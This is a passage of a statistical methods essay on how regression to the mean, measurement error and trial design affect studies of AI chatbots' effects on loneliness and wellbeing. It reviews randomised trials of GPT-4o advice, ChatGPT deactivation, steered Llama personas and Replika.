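The threshold depends heavily on which estimate of reliability researchers choose. It is 8.8 points with a reliability of 0.9 and 15.2 points with 0.7. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation*, a study of a distress questionnaire in stroke patients, notes that researchers still disagree about which estimate to use.

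Among users whose true loneliness has not changed, 2.5% will cross the threshold in the harmful direction by chance, or 25,000 out of every million such users. The index also misses most users who are harmed. Someone whose true loneliness rises by 10 points has only about a 35% chance of being counted as worse.

Most people's true loneliness changes over time, so the rate without any chatbot is usually higher than 2.5%. If r is 0.7 and the reliability is 0.8, about 5.5% of people will become reliably lonelier between surveys. Many of them really are lonelier, but a chatbot did not cause it.

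### How selection makes a product look safe

Regression to the mean changes these counts when a study recruits people with high or low scores. The figures below are for a chatbot that has no effect:

| Who takes part | Reliably lonelier | Reliably less lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| People who score above 60 | 1% | 14% |
| People who score below 40 | 14% | 1% |

A company that recruited lonely people could report that 14 users improved for every one who got worse. If the chatbot made every recruit 3 points lonelier than they would otherwise have been, only about 2.7% would count as reliably lonelier. Measurement error alone would produce 2.5% in people who had not changed, so a harmful product would look safe.

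The same caution applies to any deterioration rate from the Ash cohort, since its users had to score above a cut-off. The rate is informative only when compared with the rate in a control arm recruited the same way. Even then, detecting harm to a small minority takes a large trial. In the example where 5% of users become 10 points lonelier, the share counted as reliably lonelier rises only from 5.5% to about 6.5%. A trial would need about 9,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

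### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual harm as well as average effects. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Each participant had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 2,190 completed a follow-up two to three weeks later.

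In eight of the trial's nine arms, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These arms covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific, actionable advice, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. In the ninth, 256 people talked about a hobby or interest.

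Participants answered the same questionnaires before the conversation, just after it and at follow-up. The researchers combined 90 questions into a single wellbeing score. The table compares changes in that score between arms, in units close to standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Just after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice, all eight arms, against hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
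| The four arms with personal information against hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

At follow-up, wellbeing was 0.05 higher in the four arms where the model had personal information than in the four where it did not. The instructions about safety and actionable advice made no detectable difference.

Wellbeing rose just after the hobby conversations, but by follow-up it had roughly returned to baseline in both the advice and hobby groups. Luettgau and colleagues interpret the rise as a temporary benefit of talking to the model. But every group used the chatbot, and participants answered the same questions twice within an hour. Some of the rise could have come from initial elevation, the tendency to report more distress the first time.

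To look for individual harm, the researchers used two-question versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted people whose score rose from below the clinical threshold of 3 to 3 or more. They also counted people whose score rose by at least 2 points, which they called reliable deterioration. About 6–8% of participants in each arm got worse by these criteria. Models with one rate for all nine arms fitted the data about as well as, or better than, models with a separate rate for each arm.

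This is reasonable evidence that a single conversation about a personal problem does not harm many more people than a conversation about a hobby. It does not show that 6–8% of people were harmed, or that nobody was. Without an arm that never used the chatbot, the trial cannot separate ordinary ups and downs from harm common to all the conversations. The hobby arm was also small. If its true rate was 7%, the difference between it and the advice arms would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a rise from 7% to 9%.

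The 2-point rule is a fixed threshold, not a reliable change index calculated from the sample. Whether a 2-point rise is reliable depends on the questionnaire's measurement error. With a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, a rise would have to exceed 1.9 points to be reliable if the questionnaire's reliability were 0.8, but 2.3 points if it were 0.7.

The trial also shows that looking for harm among people who behave differently after using a chatbot can mislead. At follow-up, wellbeing changes were 0.11 worse among participants who did not follow the model's advice than among those who did. The gap was at least as large in the hobby arm, at 0.17. The researchers acknowledge that people who were already motivated to change may have been more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

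A later version of the study covers 6,474 people and adds conversations with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro. It again found no lasting difference in wellbeing between people who sought advice and those who discussed hobbies, according to a Japanese news report (山下, 2026, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*).

### Floor and ceiling effects

Some people cannot be counted as getting worse because their scores start too high. On the two-question scales in the GPT-4o trial, someone who starts at 5 or 6 cannot go up by 2 points, and anyone who starts at 3 or more has already reached the clinical threshold, so they cannot cross it. Neither measure could therefore show harm to the most distressed participants, whom a company may worry about most.

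Longer questionnaires have the same problem at their extremes. If the running example used the 20-item UCLA scale, which has a maximum score of 80, nobody who scored above 67 at baseline could rise by the required 12.4 points. This limit affects about a quarter of the people who score above 60.

At the other end of the scale, a floor effect hides improvement. If a chatbot lowered everyone's true loneliness by the same amount, people who already had the lowest possible score would show no improvement. Even in a randomised trial, the chatbot would then appear to help lonelier people more, although the difference came from the questionnaire. Before interpreting an interaction between treatment and baseline score, researchers should check how many people in each arm have the lowest or highest possible score.

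### What the spread of scores reveals

In the running example, change scores have a standard deviation of 7.7 points even when the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Large differences between people's change scores are therefore not enough to show that a chatbot helps some people and harms others.

A randomised trial provides some indirect evidence of how much the effects vary, because it shows how spread out follow-up scores are in each arm:

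variance with the chatbot = variance without it + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance of the effects with scores without it

If the variances differ by more than chance, the effect cannot be the same for everyone. If the effects averaged zero, had a standard deviation of 5 points, and were unrelated to how lonely people would otherwise have been, follow-up scores would have a standard deviation of 11.2 points with the chatbot and 10 without it. A trial would need about 630 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 200 in each arm if the researchers compared the variation left after adjusting for baseline.

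Equal variances are less informative, because the last two terms can cancel out. In the example, they cancel if the effects have a correlation of −0.25 with the scores people would have had without the chatbot, meaning the chatbot tends to help those who would otherwise have been loneliest. Both arms would then have the same average and the same spread, but if the effects are normally distributed, the chatbot would make about 16% of users more than 5 points lonelier.

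The test is also weak when harm is rare. If 5% of users become 10 points lonelier and the rest improve slightly, the standard deviation rises only from 10 to about 10.3.

### Why the worst-affected subgroup usually looks better later

Companies can also compare subgroups, such as teenagers, people who live alone or users in a particular country. This works best in a randomised trial, where each subgroup has its own control arm. Without randomisation, the comparison is subject to Lord's paradox. In simulations, *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* found that adjusting for the baseline in such comparisons could make a characteristic seem to predict change when there was no true change, even with highly reliable measures or latent variables.

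Even in a randomised trial, a company that searches many subgroups and reports the worst can find harm that isn't there. Suppose a trial of a harmless chatbot has 20 subgroups, each with 100 people in each arm, and each subgroup's estimated effect has a standard error of about one point. On average, the chatbot will appear to make the worst of the 20 subgroups 1.9 points lonelier, and there is a 40% chance that at least one subgroup will show statistically significant harm.

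If the company repeats the trial, the expected effect in that subgroup is zero. This is regression to the mean again, with subgroups instead of people. The company chose the subgroup partly because chance had made its estimate unusually bad, and that chance error will not carry over to new participants.

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each subgroup's estimate toward the average effect:

shrunken estimate = average effect + w × (subgroup estimate − average effect)

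The weight, w, is the variance of the true subgroup effects divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. It is analogous to the reliability of a person's score. Researchers can estimate the variance of the true effects by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the estimates.

If true effects vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of half a point, w is about 0.2 in the example. An apparent harm of 2 points then shrinks to 0.4, assuming that the average effect is zero. Estimates shrink more in smaller subgroups. The same 2-point estimate would shrink to about 0.1 with 25 people in each arm, but only to 1.0 with 400. This matters because the smallest subgroups have the noisiest estimates, so they tend to appear at both ends of any ranking.

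Shrinkage can hide real harm if one small group is very different from the others, because the formula treats its extreme result as mostly luck. Researchers with a specific reason to worry about a group, such as teenagers, should name it before the trial and recruit enough of its members to study it separately.

Another solution is to search for vulnerable subgroups in one part of the data and estimate the effect in the rest. The second estimate is unbiased because the held-out data weren't used to choose the subgroup. But using only half of each subgroup raises the standard error in the example from 1.0 to 1.4 points, which is too large to confirm a one-point harm. The company could instead run a new trial in the suspect subgroup alone, which would need about 800 people in each arm to detect a one-point effect.

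## Randomised trials of AI use and withdrawal

In a randomised trial, both arms regress to the mean by the same amount on average, so the artifact cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose a company recruits people who score above 60 for loneliness and randomly gives half of them a chatbot that lowers loneliness by 1 point. Both arms average 65.3 at baseline. At follow-up, the control arm averages 60.7 and the treated arm 59.7. Regression accounts for 4.6 points of the treated arm's 5.6-point fall, and the 1-point difference between the arms is the chatbot's effect.

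Random assignment also removes the conflict between change scores and ANCOVA, because the baseline difference between groups is zero on average. *Analysis of repeated measures in clinical trials using summary statistics* (Frison, 1994) shows that comparing only follow-up scores estimates the same effect, so researchers can choose among the three methods based on precision.

### How many people a trial needs

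Each method subtracts some multiple, c, of the baseline score from the follow-up score and compares the arms on the result. The multiple is 0 when researchers use follow-up scores alone, 1 for change scores, and the estimated slope for ANCOVA. If scores are equally spread out in both surveys, the variance of the result is:

variance = standard deviation² × (1 + c² − 2 × c × r)

A randomised trial can estimate the effect of AI use on wellbeing by subtracting c times each participant's baseline score from their follow-up score and comparing the group means. If baseline and follow-up scores have equal variance, the variance of the estimate is smallest when c equals r, the test-retest correlation, which is also the slope that ANCOVA estimates. Relative to the variance with follow-up scores alone (c = 0), the variance is 2(1 − r) for change scores (c = 1) and 1 − r² for ANCOVA. With r = 0.7, these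 are 0.60 and 0.51.

The number of people a trial needs is proportional to these variances. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the formula in Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, becomes:

people per arm = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × relative variance ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

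The table applies it to an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, or one point in the running example:

| Test-retest correlation (r) | Follow-up scores alone | Change scores | ANCOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,570 | 2,198 | 1,428 |
| 0.5 | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,177 |
| 0.7 | 1,570 | 942 | 801 |
| 0.9 | 1,570 | 314 | 298 |

When r is below 0.5, analysing change scores is less precise than ignoring the baseline, because subtracting the baseline adds more noise than it removes. ANCOVA is at least as precise as either alternative except in very small trials, where estimating the slope can lose more precision than the adjustment gains. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) shows that this loss soon becomes negligible as trials get larger. With 20 participants, the lost degree of freedom raises the variance of the relevant t-distribution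 by 0.7%.

ANCOVA also deals best with chance differences at baseline. Suppose the treated arm starts 1 point lonelier by chance and r is 0.7. Comparing follow-up scores would make the treatment look 0.7 points more harmful than it is, and comparing change scores would make it look 0.3 points more beneficial. ANCOVA avoids both errors by subtracting about 0.7 points from the follow-up difference. Researchers should still choose the method before they see the data, because each method is unbiased over many trials but picking whichever gives the most striking result introduces bias.

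The saving depends on guessing r correctly. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between baseline and follow-up scores on patient questionnaires in 20 trials, with follow-ups from a week to two years after randomisation. The average was 0.50, and half were between 0.41 and 0.60. If a company plans for r = 0.7 and recruits 801 people per arm, but r turns out to be 0.5, its chance of detecting the effect falls from 80% to about 64%. If a fifth of participants drop out, the company needs to recruit about 1,000 per arm to finish with 801.

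Recruiting only lonely people makes the baseline less useful, because their scores vary less. Among people who score above 60, r is about 0.4 instead of 0.7. A trial of these people would need about 950 per arm using follow-up scores alone, 830 using change scores, and 801 even with ANCOVA.

### Measuring people more than once

Frison and Stuart Pocock published formulas in 1992 for trials that average several surveys before and after randomisation. If every pair of surveys has the same correlation, r, then ANCOVA with k baseline surveys and m follow-ups has a relative variance of:

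(1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m − k × r² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.7 and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is:

| Baseline surveys | One follow-up | Two follow-ups | Four follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 801 | 565 | 447 |
| Two | 665 | 429 | 312 |

Two baseline surveys and four follow-ups reduce the required sample by about three fifths. The actual reduction is likely to be smaller, because surveys taken close together usually agree more than surveys on either side of a treatment period, so each extra one adds less information. *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials* (Ma and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which the correlation is 0.8 between surveys on the same side of the treatment period and 0.6 between baseline and follow-up. In that case, leaving out a second baseline raises the required sample by only 6.7%, and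 leaving out a second follow-up raises it by 18.5%. Using data from a trial of the computer therapy programme Beat the Blues, Ma and Wang calculated that two baselines and four follow-ups would reduce the sample by 28%.

Averaging follow-ups also changes what the trial measures. If a chatbot's effect grows steadily over a month, the average effect across four weekly surveys will be smaller than the effect at the end. Extra baseline surveys do not have this drawback.

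### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues ran their deactivation trial between May and July 2026. The participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers assigned 306 of them to 14 days without AI and 319 to a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

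These people mostly used AI for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Participants answered the UCLA Loneliness Scale at baseline, four times during the study period, and again two weeks after it ended. The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in baseline standard deviations:

| Outcome | When | Difference | p-value |
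|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | during the study period | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness | two weeks after it ended | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | during the study period | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | during the study period | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | during the study period | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Emotional state | two weeks after it ended | +0.08 | 0.29 |

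In the running example, deactivation lowered loneliness by 1 point during the study period and by 1.6 points two weeks later, though the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error. Deactivation had no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing at either time.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants take the place of small exchanges with other people. In written comments, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. The difference in daily social contact between the groups also grew over the two weeks, as expected if people were gradually changing their habits.

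In the two weeks after the study period, the 14-day group sent fewer ChatGPT messages and spent fewer minutes on ChatGPT than before the trial, but its changes in messages, sessions and minutes did not differ significantly from those in the control arm. Without a control arm, researchers might have concluded that a break from AI has a lasting effect on use. Regression to the mean could explain part of any fall shared with the control arm, because people had to be regular users to join.

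The 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time using AI than controls. The usage records came from only 326 people and were too imprecise to rule out a real difference. Still, the records are better evidence than the self-reports, because people who have just been paid to give up AI may underestimate how much they have gone back to it.

### How secure the loneliness result is

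In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the study period, compared with 74.3% of controls. The bonuses may explain the gap, since the 14-day group could earn $80 for staying off AI and controls only $5.71. If everyone who completed the survey as a control would also have completed it in the 14-day group, then about 14% of those who completed it in the 14-day group would have dropped out as controls.

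Dropout could create the whole effect only if these extra people ended about 0.74 standard deviations less lonely than the others who finished, for reasons unrelated to deactivation. A difference that large, more than 7 points in the running example, is unlikely. But a difference of 2 points would account for about a quarter of the effect. The researchers' main model also uses the answers people gave before leaving early. It assumes that these people would have answered later surveys much like those who stayed and had given the same earlier answers.

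The researchers also changed their main analysis from the preregistered ANCOVA, which compared baseline with the end of the study period, to a mixed-effects model that uses every survey. The model compares the two groups' average change from baseline across the four later surveys, so it is closer to a change-score analysis with repeated follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues report that an ANCOVA weighted for dropout gave estimates of similar size and direction.

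The result from two weeks after the study period comes from an ANCOVA of 442 people, and its p-value implies that r was about 0.7. If r was the same at the end of the study period, an unweighted ANCOVA of the 500 people who finished would have a standard error of about 0.064, and an effect of −0.10 would have a p-value of about 0.12. The main result is therefore probably statistically significant only because the analysis included the extra surveys. Including them is a sound way to gain precision, but the result would be more convincing if the researchers had preregistered their use.

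The trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect it found. The 95% confidence interval calculated from its p-value is about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. With this precision, only estimates larger than about 0.09 in either direction are statistically significant. If the true benefit were 0.05, any significant estimate of a benefit would be at least 75% too large.

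Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and the social outcomes were all self-reported. Someone who expects life without AI to be more sociable may notice and report more contact with other people. Asking controls to stop using AI for one day was partly meant to reduce this problem, because both groups then knew they were in a study of giving up AI. The lack of effect on emotional state also suggests that the 14-day group was not simply answering every question more positively.

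Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of controls stayed off AI for as long as they had agreed to. The true figures may be lower, because although the extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, the researchers relied on participants to report using other assistants on a phone, and those who reported it could lose the bonus.

The result is the best available evidence on whether everyday AI use affects loneliness, and it suggests a small harm. A replication would be much more conclusive if about 800 people finished in each arm, incentives to answer the surveys were equal, and the ANCOVA was specified in advance.

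### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and randomly vary how it behaves. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that sounded cold and formal to one that sounded warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

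The trial measured mood before and after each conversation. The relationship-seeking versions left people feeling better than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the difference in emotional health, a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

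The narrow intervals make this null result more informative than most. In the running example, they rule out an effect on emotional health larger than half a point in either direction. The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, so the trial could detect effects on attachment that did not appear in wellbeing.

The mood result and the monthly result also measure different effects, because the researchers adjusted for different baselines. They adjusted mood after each conversation for mood just before it. From the second conversation onward, earlier conversations may already have affected that starting mood, so the adjustment removes any effect carried over from previous days. The 2.5 points are therefore the immediate lift in mood from a conversation. The researchers adjusted wellbeing at the end of the month for scores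 from before the first conversation, so that comparison includes the total effect of the month's conversations.

After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. To find out whether personal conversations were harmful or political ones beneficial, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single conversation. People who discussed politics every weekday had better emotional health than this comparison group, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed personal matters were about the same. The researchers suggest that personal conversations may involve missing out on a benefit more than direct harm.

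That interpretation rests on a non-randomised comparison, as they acknowledge. Taking part in a daily paid study may itself make people feel better, or report that they do. If it raised emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations whatever the topic, then personal conversations did slight harm and political ones had no effect. Randomly assigning people to one conversation or twenty would have settled the matter.

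Dropout was a much smaller problem than in the deactivation trial. About 91% of participants who started reached the final session, with no difference between arms. Every arm required the same effort and offered the same pay, so participants had little reason to leave one arm more than another.

### A small trial of Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

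The null result does not show that Replika has no effect. The researchers analysed the 155 people who finished, and compared the groups at each survey without adjusting for baseline. With that sample and analysis, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is over four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. If the correlation between baseline and follow-up scores (r) was 0.7, an ANCOVA of the same data would have had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations.

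### What each kind of trial measures

Trials that all seem to ask whether AI affects wellbeing can be estimating effects on different people and of different changes:

| What researchers assign at random | What the trial estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a chatbot | the effect of being offered it, among people who did not already have it | trials of therapy apps |
| A period without AI | the effect of stopping for a while, among users willing to stop | Zhao and colleagues |
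| Encouragement to use a chatbot | the effect of extra use, among people who respond to the encouragement | reminders sent to a random half of users |
| A product without one feature | what the feature adds for people who use the product anyway | the memory comparison in Kirk and colleagues |

A company cannot substitute one of these trials for another. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory made no difference to users' emotional or social health, but this does not show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. The deactivation trial measured the effect of giving up AI assistants altogether, so it cannot identify which features matter.

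The easiest trial for a company to run is often a holdback, in which it releases a feature to almost everyone but withholds it from a small random group for several months. The size of that group limits precision. With a million users, a 1% holdback and r = 0.7, an ANCOVA could detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations if everyone answered both surveys. If only one user in twenty answered both, the holdback would contain 500 respondents and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.09 standard deviations. Inviting more of the holdback group to answer would improve precision more than surveying additional users who have the feature.

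Low response rates can also bias a holdback trial. If a companion feature keeps lonely people on the platform, more of them will answer the follow-up survey, and the feature will seem to make users lonelier. The company can reduce this bias by contacting everyone it assigned, including people who have left.

### Why comparing people by actual use brings the problem back

Random assignment prevents self-selection only when researchers compare the groups as assigned. If they instead sort participants by what they did, the groups are self-selected again. This applies to Fang and colleagues' finding about heavier use and Luettgau and colleagues' finding about people who followed advice.

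Leaving out people who did not comply causes the same bias. Suppose two weeks without AI has no effect on loneliness, but some people in the 14-day group have a bad week and go back to ChatGPT. If the 19% who break the rules end up 3 points lonelier than the rest, excluding them lowers the group's average loneliness by about 0.6 points. Deactivation would then appear to reduce loneliness by more than half the amount Zhao and colleagues found. The researchers could not fix this by excluding similar people from the control arm, because they cannot know which controls would have broken a two-week ban.

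Analyses of how an effect came about have the same problem. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Zhao and colleagues estimated that more time socialising and greater satisfaction with it after one week explained part of the later fall in loneliness. But they did not assign how much people socialised, and someone who was becoming less lonely for other reasons may have gone out more.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem by comparing participants by assigned group, whether or not they complied. In the deactivation trial, it estimates the effect of assigning people to 14 days without AI when some will not manage it. This is the relevant estimate for a company considering a voluntary two-week break, but it usually understates the effect of actually staying off AI.

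Researchers can estimate the effect of use itself by treating the random assignment as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes use but affects the outcome in no other way:

effect of use = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use between the arms

If 81% of the 14-day group complied and nobody in the control arm stayed off AI for two weeks, the effect of full compliance is −0.10 ÷ 0.81, or about −0.12 standard deviations. This is probably a slight overestimate. The formula assumes that people who broke the rules got no benefit, but someone who first used AI on the twelfth day had still gone eleven days without it.

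The same formula makes encouragement designs possible when a company cannot ethically or practically deny people a product. Suppose the company sends a random half of its users a reminder about a companion feature. Of the reminded users, 30% use the feature, compared with 20% of the others, and the reminded group's average loneliness is 0.1 points lower. Dividing 0.1 by the 10-percentage-point difference in use (0.10) gives an estimated 1-point reduction in loneliness for the people who used the feature because of the reminder.

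Besides random assignment, this estimate requires that the reminder not affect loneliness directly, for example by making people feel that someone is thinking of them. The reminder must also not discourage anyone from using the feature. Even if both conditions hold, the result applies only to people whose use depends on a reminder, and not to committed users who would have used the feature anyway. An encouragement trial may therefore be of little use to a company worried about its heaviest users.

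Encouragement designs also need very large samples. If a reminder changes the behavior of only one person in ten, a one-point effect is diluted to a tenth of a point. Detecting that requires 100 times as many people as detecting the full effect, or about 80,000 per arm with ANCOVA and r = 0.7. A large platform could recruit that many, and doubling the share of people who respond to the reminder would cut the number to about 20,000.

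## Designs for when random assignment is impossible

Companies cannot always withhold a product at random. A feature may reach every user before anyone thinks to study it, or a law may decide who can have it, and outside researchers rarely control access at all. They can still reduce regression artifacts by surveying people several times before they start, or by finding a change in access that users did not choose. Each design rests on an assumption that researchers can partly test:

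| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated baselines | users at follow-up and at a baseline taken after the survey that selected them | scores have settled by the later baseline | see whether the average is still moving between baselines |
| Difference-in-differences | changes in a group that an event affects and a group that it does not | parallel trends | repeat the comparison over earlier periods |
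| Matching on the baseline | users and non-users with the same earlier score | no confounding given baseline | see whether the groups also agree on surveys not used for matching |
| Regression discontinuity | people just above and just below a cut-off | without the treatment, outcomes would vary smoothly with the score | look for jumps in earlier characteristics at the cut-off |

### Repeated baselines

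When a study recruits lonely people, the survey that selects them should not also serve as the baseline. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends selecting people on one measurement and using one from a different occasion in the analysis.

In the running example, people who score above 60 at screening average 65.3. Nobody's true loneliness changes, but on the noisy scale the same people average 60.7 both in a second survey a week later and at follow-up. The errors in the second survey are independent of the screening errors, so measuring change from the second survey removes the whole 4.6-point artifact.

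The good scale gives a different result because most of the fall on that scale is slow recovery. Recruits still average 63.7 a week after screening, then drop to 60.7 by follow-up without any help, so the second baseline removes only a third of the artifact. Even if researchers delayed the second baseline by the length of the follow-up period, scores would still fall 2.4 points afterward. A third baseline helps researchers see this, since an average that is still falling before anyone has used the chatbot will probably keep falling afterward.

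*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* covers a similar problem in pain trials, where a person who enters during a flare may change more in the first weeks than later. It suggests assessing symptoms repeatedly before treatment to establish how bad they were to begin with.

### Surveys from before sign-up

Earlier surveys can also show whether people signed up at an unusually bad moment. Take the users who average 50 in the long run but join only when they are lonelier than usual, and suppose that half of any temporary loneliness fades each month:

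| Months from sign-up | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loneliness | 50.5 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |

A study that began at sign-up would show loneliness falling by 2.2 points in the first month. Comparing the month before sign-up with the month after would correctly show no change, because loneliness rose before sign-up at the same pace as it fell afterward.

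Chabé-Ferret (2012), in *Matching vs Differencing when Estimating Treatment Effects with Panel Data*, worked out when this symmetric comparison is valid for job training, where earnings dip before people enrol. People must decide whether to enrol based on their current situation, fluctuations in earnings must stay the same size over time, and average earnings must be linearly related to how attractive the programme is. In simulations with realistic earnings, departures from the ideal conditions severely biased both symmetric comparisons and matching on past earnings.

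Chatbot users' loneliness may not rise and fall symmetrically around sign-up. If people take a month to act on feeling lonely, their loneliness peaks a month before sign-up, and the symmetric comparison shows a false benefit of 3.3 points. A break-up has the opposite effect because it raises loneliness suddenly and the loneliness fades slowly. If someone scored 50 a month before sign-up, 60 on the day and 55 a month later, the chatbot would seem to have made them 5 points lonelier. Researchers therefore need several surveys before and after sign-up, not just one matching pair.

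A company can collect these surveys only from people it already has contact with, such as members of a regular panel or users of its other products. A waiting list is less useful because people join it after their distress has risen, so surveys of them capture only the recovery.

### Difference-in-differences around an event

In a difference-in-differences study, researchers subtract the average change in an unaffected group from the average change in an affected one. The arithmetic is the same as for change scores, but the design is stronger because an outside event, not the user's mood, determines when exposure changes. Tennant and colleagues distrust change scores in most observational data but make an exception for such natural experiments.

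Suppose a companion app bars everyone under 18. Researchers survey its 17- and 18-year-old users before the announcement and again two months after the ban. Loneliness falls by 2 points among the 17-year-olds and by 0.5 among the 18-year-olds, so the ban appears to have lowered it by 1.5. But the 17-year-olds might have improved more anyway, for example because the 18-year-olds had just left school. If 17-year-olds also improved by 0.5 points more than 18-year-olds among people who never used the app, subtracting that difference leaves an effect of 1 point. This estimate assumes that, without the ban, the age difference in improvement would have been the same for users and non-users. Researchers could test this assumption by running the same analysis on the previous year's surveys, where the result should be about zero.

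The first survey has to come before the ban is announced, because users who know it is coming may cut back early or become upset. An outage avoids this problem because nobody expects it, but it usually lasts only hours. If the company was already sending out daily surveys, researchers can use an outage to measure how people feel when a companion suddenly disappears, but not how they would feel after months without one. A product change that reaches iPhone users some weeks before Android users allows a longer comparison.

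Ding and Li (2019) point out in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* that parallel trends can also hold on one scale and fail on another. If spring lowers everyone's loneliness by 5%, a group averaging 60 falls by 3 points and a group averaging 50 falls by 2.5. The half-point difference would look like a small benefit of whatever happened to the lonelier group. Choosing a comparison group with a similar starting level reduces this problem, but how researchers choose it matters.

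### How matching can create regression to the mean

Researchers often match each user with a non-user who had the same baseline score and then compare how their scores change. In 2018, Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield showed that this matching can bias a comparison that would have been unbiased without it, as Ham and Miratrix recount in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022).

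Suppose that users of a companion app always average 60 for loneliness, that non-users always average 50, and that the within-group slope is 0.7. A researcher matches users and non-users who all score 55. By follow-up, each matched group has drifted back toward its own average, as heavy and light users did in the ANCOVA example:

| | One survey earlier | Baseline, used for matching | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
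| Matched users | 56.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Matched non-users | 53.5 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The app seems to have made its users 3 points lonelier, although comparing changes without matching would have given the correct answer of zero. The false effect is (1 − b) × D, as in an ANCOVA, because matching also adjusts for the baseline.

The earlier survey shows the problem. If the app had caused the gap, the matched groups would have been about equally lonely in both surveys taken before people started using the app. This check works only if researchers did not use the earlier survey for matching. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) finds that a test for parallel trends in a matched sample does not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful matching, and recommends reporting results with and without matching.

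### When matching helps

Andrew Ryan, a health policy researcher, found that matching on earlier outcomes reduced bias, which seemed to contradict Daw and Hatfield. Melissa Garrido, a health services researcher at Boston University, explains how further simulations resolved the disagreement. Matching can help when both groups come from one population and people receive the treatment because of their earlier outcomes, but it can do harm when the groups come from different populations.

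If an app with no effect attracted the lonelier members of a single population, matched users and non-users would still be equally lonely at follow-up, and the researcher would correctly find no effect. If the researcher didn't match them and the groups had the same 10-point baseline gap, regression to the mean would look like a 3-point benefit.

Real groups often differ for lasting reasons and have trends that are not perfectly parallel. Ham and Miratrix studied this case with a model in which a fixed, unmeasured characteristic, such as living alone, affects the outcome more at some times than at others. Both methods are then biased, and the better choice depends on how reliably the baseline score reflects that characteristic and how far the trends are from parallel.

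Suppose the reliability is 0.8, the baseline gap is 10 points, and the gap would have widened to 12 without the app. Comparing changes then overstates the harm by 2 points, and matching overstates it by 2.4. If the gap would have widened to 15, comparing changes overstates the harm by 5 points and matching by 3. In this example, matching has the smaller error if the gap would have grown beyond 12.5 points or shrunk below 8.3.

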